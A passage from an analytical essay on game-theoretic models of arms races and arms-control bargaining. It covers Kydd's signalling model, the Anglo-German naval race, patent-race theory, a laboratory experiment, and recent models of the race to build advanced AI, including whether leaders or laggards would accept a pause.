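- If State 2 is sceptical, it refuses, and State 1 has to show what it can afford. A rich State 1 arms heavily and wins the concession in the second round. A poor one spends only enough to deter State 2, and the division stays as it was.

War does not follow in either case. By the time the states could attack, each has learned the other's strength from its spending, so they can find a division that both prefer to fighting.

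A variant of the running example illustrates how sceptical State 2, the laggard, has to be. Suppose the leader claims a 0.8 chance of winning and demands a limit worth 0.77 to itself, but the laggard suspects that the odds are even and that 0.50 would be fair. If the laggard refuses, both build for a while, each loses 0.05 by doing so, and they then learn the true odds and sign a limit that reflects them. Refusing leaves the laggard 0.05 worse off if the claim is true and 0.22 better off if it is false. The laggard should therefore refuse unless it is more than about 81% sure that the claim is true.

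Kydd drew two conclusions that support critics of arms control. First, states find arms control hardest to achieve when they most need it, in a dispute where uncertainty could lead to war. Second, an arms race, though it occurs at a tense time, does not necessarily make war more likely, and may even make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. Arlt goes a little further, arguing that the race in this model leads to peace because it gives the states the information they need for a settlement.

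His conclusions depend on what the states are uncertain about. In a model that Kydd published in 1997, also described by Arlt, each state is unsure whether the other is aggressive or only wants security. Two states that only want security, but fear that the other is aggressive, both build weapons. Each sees the other's build-up as a sign of aggression, and both attack. Military spending is much better evidence of what a state can afford than of what it wants. The 1997 model also gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, which the 2000 model leaves out, so uncertainty about motives may not explain the whole difference in results.

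Racing to find out who is ahead is also expensive and can be dangerous. If the trial of strength in the variant above carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, with D = 1, the laggard should give way once it thought the leader's claim was more than about 29% likely to be true. The danger would make bluffing easier and leave the laggard less likely to find out who was ahead. Spying can sometimes provide the information more cheaply, as American code-breaking did at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22.

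### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany competed in battleships from about 1898, when Germany passed the first of its navy laws, until the First World War. Britain led throughout. According to *To Arms Control or Not*, the German plan depended on the assumption that Britain could not concentrate its large fleet in the North Sea. This was mistaken. Britain allied itself with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and brought much of its fleet home.

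Britain also overestimated Germany. In 1909 the British government feared that German yards were secretly building ahead of schedule, and it eventually ordered eight large warships for that year, but the German ships did not appear as early as it had feared. Schelling and Halperin would have expected governments to overestimate in this way when they know that their information is poor.

The race then showed which country could more easily pay, which is what State 2 does not know in Kydd's model. Britain raised taxes on income and wealth to fund both battleships and old-age pensions. In Germany, the Reichstag refused to extend the inheritance tax in 1909, and Chancellor Bülow resigned.

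In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore an agreement between the two countries. Britain wanted Germany to cut back a new navy bill, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war on the continent. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed, and Germany passed the bill that spring.

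In March, Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, proposed a building holiday. He told Parliament that if Germany built none of the three large ships it planned for the following year, Britain would drop the five it would otherwise build. He repeated the idea in 1913, but Germany never accepted.

Churchill had also set a target of 16 modern battleships for every ten German ones. If influence was proportional to the number of battleships, a holiday that froze the fleets near that ratio would have been worth about 0.38 to Germany. With the costs in the running example, Germany should have refused only if it put its chance of winning the race above 0.59. If it thought the race carried no risk of disaster, a chance above 0.43 would have been enough. Either belief would have been optimistic for a country that was being outbuilt. But the refusal is weak evidence of optimism, because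 Germany had other reasons to refuse. It wanted to use its fleet to obtain the neutrality promise, and a holiday would have left its shipyards without work.

*To Arms Control or Not* offers a different explanation, that a government determined to complete a naval programme will not give it up in exchange for equal restraint by a rival. The paper's main comparison also suggests that better information is not enough to get rivals to negotiate. The Soviet-American nuclear competition involved decades of arms talks, while the Anglo-French naval rivalry of the nineteenth century had none, and the paper concludes that differences in intelligence do not explain the contrast. The superpowers had linked their arms competition to their wider diplomacy, while Britain and France largely had not. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Haldane mission shows that this link can also make a deal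 harder, because the diplomacy that brought a British minister to Berlin also made neutrality one of the terms.

Germany fell behind Britain even though no treaty limited its fleet. From 1912 Britain ordered roughly twice as many large warships as Germany, and in 1913 Germany put much of its new military spending into the army. Early that year Admiral Tirpitz, who had designed the German programme, told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. This fits Kydd's account fairly well, because both governments had learned from years of building what Britain could afford, and the weaker side came to tolerate a ratio it had originally planned to overturn.

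The outbreak of war in August 1914 does not fit the peaceful ending of Kydd's model, though the war is not a clean test of the model either. The crisis began in the Balkans and spread through the continental alliances, after the naval race had eased. Both governments had learned much about who would win at sea, but that knowledge was of very little use in predicting who would win on land.

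## How the size of the gap changes the cost of racing

So far each side's race cost has been fixed at c = 0.05, whatever the gap between them. In practice, a leader may ease off when its rival is far behind, and the rival may stop spending if it has little hope of winning. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s by studying patent races, in which firms pay for research and only the first to make a discovery gets the patent.

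Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compared the problem to a running race in which running is painful, and more painful the faster one runs. A runner who starts well behind may decide there is no point in trying, which lets the leader win at a comfortable pace.

### Why a laggard drops out

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) argued that a laggard stays in a race only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader and becoming the favourite, and that a chance of winning is not enough by itself.

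In the simplest model, two firms do research at a fixed speed, and a firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery at any given moment. The patent is valuable enough to make research profitable for one firm, but not to cover the costs of two firms that both continue until one makes the discovery. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it always has more experience, though the other could still win by luck.

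The laggard drops out at once, however small the head start. Research loses money until a firm has built up enough experience. The leader is the first to reach the point where it would carry on even against a rival that never quit. The laggard would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Because it can foresee this, it has no reason to spend money on the race until then.

A laggard may stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. When research has two stages, the laggard might finish the first stage before the leader does, and the leader may then quit instead. A laggard can also catch up unseen if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues found that halving this delay halves the largest gap at which a laggard will still compete. With no delay, any lead makes the laggard quit.

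If weapons races work the same way, good intelligence makes them cheaper, because the side that is behind gives up sooner when it can't advance in secret. A limit would then save less.

### A short race solved backwards

The model with delays is simple enough to solve by backward induction, which means working out the last moves first and using them to work out the earlier ones. In each round, both firms choose at the same time whether to stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. The first to finish wins. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

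In this example, the prize is worth 1, a step costs 0.02, a sprint costs 0.15, and the leader is one step from the finish.

If the two firms are level, both sprint. One step would be enough to finish, but a firm that took only one would lose to a rival that took two. Each firm pays 0.15 for an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.35.

If the laggard is one step behind, both sides have to be unpredictable. If the laggard were certain to quit, the leader would save effort by taking a single step, but then the laggard could sprint and tie. If the leader were certain to sprint, the laggard would quit. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 70% of the time. The laggard's expected gain from a possible tie then equals the 0.15 it gives up by sprinting, so it gains nothing on average by trying. The laggard sprints 26% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between sprinting and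 taking a single step.

If the laggard is two steps behind, it can't finish in time, so it quits and the leader wins for 0.02.

| Laggard's position | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Leader's chance of winning | Acceptable range for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| One step behind | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Two steps behind | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 to 1 |

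This race carries no risk of disaster, so the width of the range equals the two sides' total spending. It shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 when one side gets a step ahead, and to 0.02 when the lead grows to two.

One round earlier, the leader has two steps left and the laggard four. If the laggard sprinted, it would spend 0.15 and have two steps left, while the leader would have at most one. Being one step behind is worth nothing to the laggard, so it quits immediately. The same argument applies to earlier rounds, and Fudenberg and colleagues proved that a laggard two or more steps behind always drops out.

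Rivals who are level waste more when they have further to go. With two steps left, each expects a payoff of 0.35. With four steps left, they have to sprint twice, and each expects 0.20. With six steps left, each expects only 0.05, so both would accept any limit worth between 0.05 and 0.95 to each.

### Races decided by position and races decided by chance

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck in which two players take turns deciding how far to advance. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's effort only in the first stage, if at all. If neither player starts far enough ahead to make the other give up, the first mover jumps to a position that does, then continues at the pace it would choose alone.

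The lead a player needs to make its rival quit depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that values the prize much more than its rival does can make the rival quit even when it is further from the finish.

Vickers's thesis also covers a race in which one player cares only about stopping the other from winning. This aim gives that player an advantage, and its rival may give up even if the rival is closer to the finish, more efficient and keener on the prize. Some governments may want a weapon mainly so that an enemy does not get it first. A ban that held would give such a government nearly everything it could gain by winning, so its x could be close to 1 even under equal terms.

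A lead is less decisive when progress depends partly on chance. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which effort raises the chance of progress but does not guarantee it. In its main model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and effort increases as the gap closes.

The thesis models a version of this race as a tug-of-war, in which the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. If each player's effort when they are level is set at 1, a leader that is one stage ahead still works at 1, while the laggard drops to a half. With a two-stage lead, the leader drops to a half and the laggard to an eighth. Neither player ever stops completely, but the leader becomes more likely to complete the next stage first as its lead grows. Its chance is two-thirds with a one-stage lead and four-fifths with a two-stage lead.

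Vickers also solved a race to a finishing line in which costs rise with the square of effort. The first two columns of figures below are his, for the case where the leader has one stage left and the prize is worth 1. The remaining columns follow from those two.

| Laggard's position | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Acceptable range for x |
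|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| One stage behind | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.62 to 0.92 |
| Two stages behind | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.83 to 0.99 |

A one-stage lead lowers total spending only from about 0.33 to 0.30, although both players put in much less effort at first. The saving is small because the laggard has a 40% chance of completing the next stage before the leader finishes, which would leave the two level in the most intense part of the race. The leader expects to spend slightly more than it would if they were already level. A lead greatly reduces total spending only when the laggard has little chance of closing the gap.

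### What this does to the acceptable range

In the running example, r is 0.1 and D is 1, so the width of the acceptable range is 0.30 + 2c. Suppose c is 0.15 when the two sides are level and 0.02 when one has a secure lead. The range is then 0.60 wide in the first case and 0.34 in the second, instead of 0.40 in both.

At parity, racing is worth 0.20 to each side, so both accept any x from 0.20 to 0.80. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.02, racing is worth 0.60 to the leader and 0.06 to the laggard, so x has to be between 0.60 and 0.94. As its lead grows, the leader demands more, both because it is more likely to win and because c falls. It would accept an equal split until its p passed 0.83 if c stayed at 0.15, but only until p passed 0.69 with c at 0.02.

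Most of the remaining 0.34 comes from the risk of disaster. If the race carried no such risk, the range would be 0.30 wide at parity and 0.04 wide with the secure lead. At p = 0.8, the leader would then sign only a limit worth at least 0.78 to it, and the laggard would concede no more than 0.82.

These figures assume that the laggard is still racing. With c = 0.02 and the example's risk of disaster, the laggard would stop racing once the leader's p passed about 0.87, and a limit would then benefit the leader very little.

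An equalising limit also becomes riskier for a leader. If the limit collapsed and left the two sides level, the leader would go from a low-cost race that it would probably win to a high-cost race with even odds. The value of racing to the leader would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, a loss of 0.40, compared with a loss of 0.27 if c were fixed at 0.05. The prospect of a high-cost race may discourage both sides from abandoning the limit once they have joined, but the leader has to consider it before signing.

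On this theory, the best time for a limit is while the sides are level and far from the finish. Vickers's players work less hard then than they do near the finish, but they have more of the race left to run. With three stages to go, each expects to spend about 0.28 and end up with only 0.22, so a limit could save more than it would at the last stage.

### From patents to weapons

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage patent race in which progress depends partly on chance. The leader does more research than the laggard, and both work harder if the laggard catches up. The political scientist Vally Koubi extended their model to weapons in *Military Technology Races* (1999).

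The later years of the Anglo-German naval race roughly fit this pattern. Britain built more ships than Germany, which was shifting its focus to its army. But Germany also had reasons on land for that shift, and it never stopped building ships.

States are less likely than firms to drop out. In the patent models, the firm that is behind quits because the prize can't cover both firms' costs if they both keep racing. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may keep spending even if its chance of winning is poor. Quitting also ends a firm's losses, whereas a state that stops arming may face new demands from a rival it can no longer deter.

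Coming second is also worth something in many weapons races. A firm that makes a discovery after its rival has patented it may get nothing, but the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by becoming the second country to build an atomic bomb.

Many arms races have no finishing line, so they have no last step to reason backwards from. The tug-of-war model fits them better, since a state may win by getting far enough ahead for its rival to accept its position. Vickers thought few economic competitions worked this way, but Huntington meant something close to this by winning an arms race.

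Other arms races are a series of contests, one for each new generation of weapons. Vickers modelled a series of patent races between two firms and found that one firm may become steadily more dominant, or the lead may keep changing hands. Fierce competition to sell the product favours dominance, while milder competition can let the loser of one race win the next. This competition has no obvious equivalent for two navies. But if the lead tends to change hands, even a large lead is contested, and c should stay high.

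Effort also depends on how large each side believes the gap is. A leader that overestimates its rival, as Britain did in 1909, may keep spending as much as it would in an even race.

### A laboratory arms race

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) tested unequal starts with 228 students at Monash University in Australia. They played in pairs for 13 rounds under one of four versions of the rules. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A player with more rockets could pay AU$1.50 to strike. The victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of any later earnings. A strike between players with equal numbers of rockets disabled both.

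This is only a partial test of the patent-race theory, because there was no prize for getting ahead. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would never have bought a rocket or attacked. Any arming came from fear or from other motives that the patent models leave out.

In 29 pairs, both players started with no rockets. In another 30, one player started with half a rocket, so the two could never have the same number. Players spent an average of AU$7.22 each on rockets in the equal pairs and AU$2.43 in the unequal ones. As in the theory, players armed more heavily when neither began with an advantage.

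This difference arose partly because strikes cut races short. A strike occurred in 21 of the 30 unequal pairs, compared with 13 of the 29 equal ones, and disabled players had little reason to keep buying. In pairs with no strike, average spending was AU$3.17 with a head start and AU$10.38 without one, but those pairs may have been more peaceful to begin with. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this problem and doubt that it explains the whole drop.

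Another version of the game supports them. It kept the head start but also let the players bargain over an extra AU$7 in every round, which a strike would end. Only 7 of 26 pairs had a strike, a lower rate than in the equal pairs, yet average spending was only AU$3.27. The bargaining may have made players less inclined to arm, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Small leads were the most dangerous. In the unequal pairs without bargaining, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

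The patent models leave out war, so they omit this danger of an unequal race. In the experiment, a strike ruined only its victim if one player was ahead, but a real war would probably harm both sides. In the running example, if a lead cut c from 0.15 to 0.02 but raised the risk of a shared disaster from 0.10 to about 0.19, the acceptable range would be as wide as at parity.

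## Models of the AI race, where disaster would strike winner and loser alike

In the running example, the chance of a shared disaster is 0.10 whatever the two sides do, but models of the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually let the racers choose their own level of risk. A developer that skips safety work gets ahead faster, but if it builds a system that nobody can control, its rivals suffer too. The size of a lead therefore affects both who is likely to win and how dangerous the race is.

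### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

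Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can win only by cutting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s and the enmity between the teams is e, the laggard gets about s − Δ by overtaking the leader and s(1 − e) by letting it win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most careful the leader can be without tempting the laggard to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 50%. If the enmity stays at 0.8, the leader takes every precaution once its lead reaches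 0.8.

The leader always wins in this version, so its p is 1 however small its lead. But a narrow lead is worth little, because the leader has to take large risks to keep it. At e = 1, where losing is worth 0 as in the running example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead expects only 0.20 from racing. A leader would refuse an equal split only if its lead were above 0.5. Patent racers spend the most, and these teams take the most risk, when they are level, so in both cases a close race is the one most worth avoiding.

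Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

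A higher μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams gain less by cutting corners. Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead does not know whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. If both capabilities are known, two strong teams will also take risks when they are closely matched in capability. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the second row, but safer in the third, where the teams are less hostile.

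Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If no team knows any capabilities and e and μ are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

### Luck and information

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised it to two states whose chances of winning depend on the gap between their scores. A state ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50.

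States usually take more risks in a more decisive race, because the same sacrifice of safety improves their odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's strength makes the race safer. States will compete less if they discover they are far apart, but will cut corners if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit from distant ones only when the race is highly decisive. In a case they plot, with strong enmity, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 6. Below that, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

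This matters for arms control because governments often exchange information before they agree on limits. In a highly decisive race, two hostile states that opened their laboratories and found they were level might take more risks, unless a limit followed quickly.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the claim about decisiveness. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have raised its enmity towards Germany whatever the physicists had learned.

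Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival, and it can still suffer from its rival's carelessness.

Neither model includes a treaty, so neither shows what terms a leader would accept. Two more recent models compare racing with an agreement, with apparently opposite results about which side would block the agreement.

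### An agreement worth the same to both sides

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", discussed devices that would be built into AI chips so that states could check or restrict how others used them. An appendix works out when two powers would keep an agreement that relied on such devices. The agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning the race is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, a side with winning probability p prefers the agreement when

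U(1 − r)p < 1.

In the paper's example, U = 1.5 and r = 0.1, so a side prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 0.74. The paper derives this condition for a side considering breaking an agreement, where p is its chance of winning after cheating. It then applies the same reasoning to joining an agreement, where a head start gives the leader a higher chance of winning.

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse at these values, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it. Aarne and Petrie correctly write that such a leader might still join given plausible values, but those values have to differ slightly from the ones in their example. The leader joins if U is below about 1.39 or if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%.

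The paper also gives a level of risk above which the agreement holds even if a side that cheats is certain to win. It prints this threshold as 1/U, but setting p = 1 in its inequality gives 1 − 1/U. The two formulas agree at U = 2, where both give 50%. At U = 1.5 the threshold is 33%, not 67%, so cooperation is easier than the printed formula implies. At U = 4 it is 75%, not 25%, so cooperation is much harder. The error does not affect the figure of 0.74.

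Dividing by U, the value of winning, converts their numbers to the units of the running example. If winning is worth 1.5 and an agreement is worth 1, each side's share is 0.67, and the two shares add up to 1.33, more than the whole prize. This would make sense if governments valued the security of their present position nearly as much as domination. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between such governments and those that value every extra resource equally, for which they thought U would be between 2 and 10. At U = 2, each side's share is 0.50, and a leader refuses the agreement once its chance of winning passes 0.56.

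Their cut-off is close to the 0.72 in the running example, but partly by coincidence. An equal split is worth less in that example, at 0.50, but a disaster is much worse than losing, and racing also costs money.

They acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by machines. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the highest p at which a side would join the agreement would fall from 0.74 to 0.61, because a state that expects to survive defeat has less to fear from a race.

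Although they describe the agreement as keeping the current balance of power, they assume that balance is roughly even, so a leader gets no more from the agreement than a laggard does. They note that a laggard could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. In their example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would need concessions that raise the agreement's value to it from 1 to 1.08. The laggard expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could give up much more than that and still be better off than if it raced.

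### A pause that keeps the odds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would be in a state's own interest to have a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every economically relevant field. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

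Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that pauses is slower but perfectly safe. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, so its safety level s is 0.85. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

If both states do the same thing, each wins with its usual probability p. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to

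p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)exp(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ.

The letter σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. When it is small, a little extra speed makes a large difference to who wins.

Suppose the rival pauses and W = 1. Pausing is then worth p to a state, and racing is worth p′[s − (1 − s)C], so it pauses if

p ≥ p′[s − (1 − s)C].

Since p/p′ equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − exp(−B)), this rearranges to

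C ≥ (1 − p)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the condition is roughly C ≥ 5.18(1 − p) − 1.

| State's chance if both pause | Its chance if it races alone | Catastrophe cost needed for it to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.66 |

A negative figure means that the 90% leader would pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. Racing could raise its chance of winning by only eight percentage points, and 15% of its victories would end in disaster. The 10% laggard can more than triple its chance by racing, so it would pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 3.66 times as bad as victory would be good.

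The laggard's threshold is lower if less depends on winning or if the technology is more uncertain. If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 2.26. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, the same gap in capability gives the leader only a 75% chance of winning, and the laggard's threshold falls to 1.64.

Roussel and colleagues derived a similar condition for a state whose rival is racing. Together the two conditions give the stable outcomes:

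| Odds if both do the same | Catastrophe cost C | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Below 1.59 | Both race |
| Even | 1.59 to 8.86 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Even | Above 8.86 | Both pause |
| 90% to 10% | Below 0.97 | Both race |
| 90% to 10% | 0.97 to 3.66 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 90% to 10% | Above 3.66 | Both pause |

A secure lead therefore makes a pause harder to sustain for some values of C and easier for others. If C is 2, two evenly matched states can pause as long as they trust each other, but a laggard with a 10% chance of winning will race whatever the leader does. If C is 5, evenly matched states still need trust to pause. Trust is unnecessary when one state has a 90% chance of winning, because that state will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best by pausing too.

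These thresholds apply to keeping to a pause. The condition for joining one is much easier to meet. At W = 1, a mutual pause is worth p to a state and a mutual race is worth 0.85p − 0.15C, so both states prefer the pause whatever their odds of winning, provided C is not negative. The earlier freeze that set x equal to p had the same property for the same reason.

The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading here. In the formula, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and the leader is still the likely winner. This is closer to an agreement to develop AI carefully than to a ban. Under a real ban, the leader would give up its 90% chance of a safe victory, at least for as long as the ban lasted, so the ban might be worth much less than 0.90 to it.

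### Why the two models blame different sides

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the strong leader refuses the agreement, while in Roussel and colleagues' model, the weak laggard races. The results differ mainly because Aarne and Petrie's agreement is worth the same to both sides, while Roussel and colleagues' pause leaves the leader as likely to win as before.

Swapping these assumptions reverses both results. If the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's example gives each side its chance of winning, p, times the value of winning, a leader with an 80% chance of winning joins, because the agreement is worth 1.20 to it and racing is worth 1.08. The laggard also joins, since it gets 0.30 from the agreement and 0.27 from racing.

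Now suppose that the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model divides the prize equally, but leaves each state's ability to race as it was. The table gives the catastrophe cost needed before each state would join and keep the pause, with a 90% leader and W = 1:

| What the pause does | Leader joins | Leader keeps | Laggard joins | Laggard keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the odds | Any C | Any C | Any C | 3.66 |
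| Divides the prize equally | 1.77 | 2.25 | Any C | Any C |

With an equal division, the laggard has no reason to race, because the pause gives it 0.50 and racing alone would give it at most 0.28. The leader expects 0.83 from racing alone if a catastrophe is no worse than losing, so it will accept half only if it considers a catastrophe considerably worse than losing.

The models also differ in which decisions they cover. Aarne and Petrie's inequality applies both to joining an agreement and to keeping it, while Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for the leader and the laggard assume that a pause already exists.

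Terms between these two extremes may work better than either. At C = 2, the 90% leader would keep a pause that gives it a share of at least about 0.54, and the laggard would keep one that gives it at least about 0.18. Both would therefore keep a pause that gives the leader between about 0.54 and 0.82. The laggard would break a pause that preserved the current odds, and the leader would break one that made them equal.

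### Models with no leader

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, models two identical countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates, and exactly one gets there first.

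Let G be the extra benefit of being first, and K the expected harm to each country if either accelerates. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to h. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − h)G and an expected loss of K. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and a stag hunt if the loss is larger. With h = 0.2 and G = 1, the two are equal at K = 0.30, for example a 15% chance of a disaster whose harm is twice the benefit of being first.

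The RAND model cannot show how a lead changes the incentives, because its countries are identical, but its comparison can easily be extended to unequal ones. Under a pause that preserves each country's chance of winning, a country with a 90% chance could gain at most 0.10G by accelerating, while one with a 10% chance could gain up to 0.90G. The laggard is therefore more tempted to accelerate, and this does not depend on the particular formula that Roussel and colleagues used.

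In another version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. This helps cooperation if careful development earns more than accelerated development. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 0.10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development needs to earn only about 0.011 more per round than accelerated development to offset that difference. At a 50% chance, it needs to earn 0.10 more. But accelerated development could easily earn more, since it produces better products sooner, and then the wait for AGI makes restraint harder.

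Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had earlier made a stronger claim in *The Manhattan Trap*. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the race is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, and that racing makes great-power war and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. In the RAND model, this amounts to claiming that K is larger than any gain from accelerating. That is a judgement about the size of the danger, so a government that thinks the danger is small can accept the logic and still race.

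Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, reaches a gloomier result in a game between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions in which the two might cooperate appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

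### Stopping because a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, began from this exchange and asked how far two such firms would race.

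In one model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading technology advances, but disappears once both firms have stopped.

Each firm can compare the added risk of disaster from a further advance with the percentage by which that advance would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the gain has fallen to 1%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point. They need no treaty, because a firm that stops knows its rival will then want to stop as well.

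The firms may still go further than is good for them. Until they stop, each acts as though it could pull ahead of a rival that is standing still, when the rival is in fact advancing just as fast. Both therefore take on the added risk of disaster but miss out on much of the extra profit they hoped for.

The result also requires each firm to see quickly when the other stops and to trust it to act rationally. If firms learn of a stop only after a very long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same is true if each firm thinks the other is too likely to race regardless.

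Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leading technology creates danger. The firms in their model start level, so the paper does not examine what this implies for a laggard. If the assumption is right, a laggard could catch up with a leader that had stopped without adding any risk. Fear of disaster would therefore give the laggard no reason to stop while it was behind, and a pause that kept the gap open would have to rely on something else.

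### When the odds drop out

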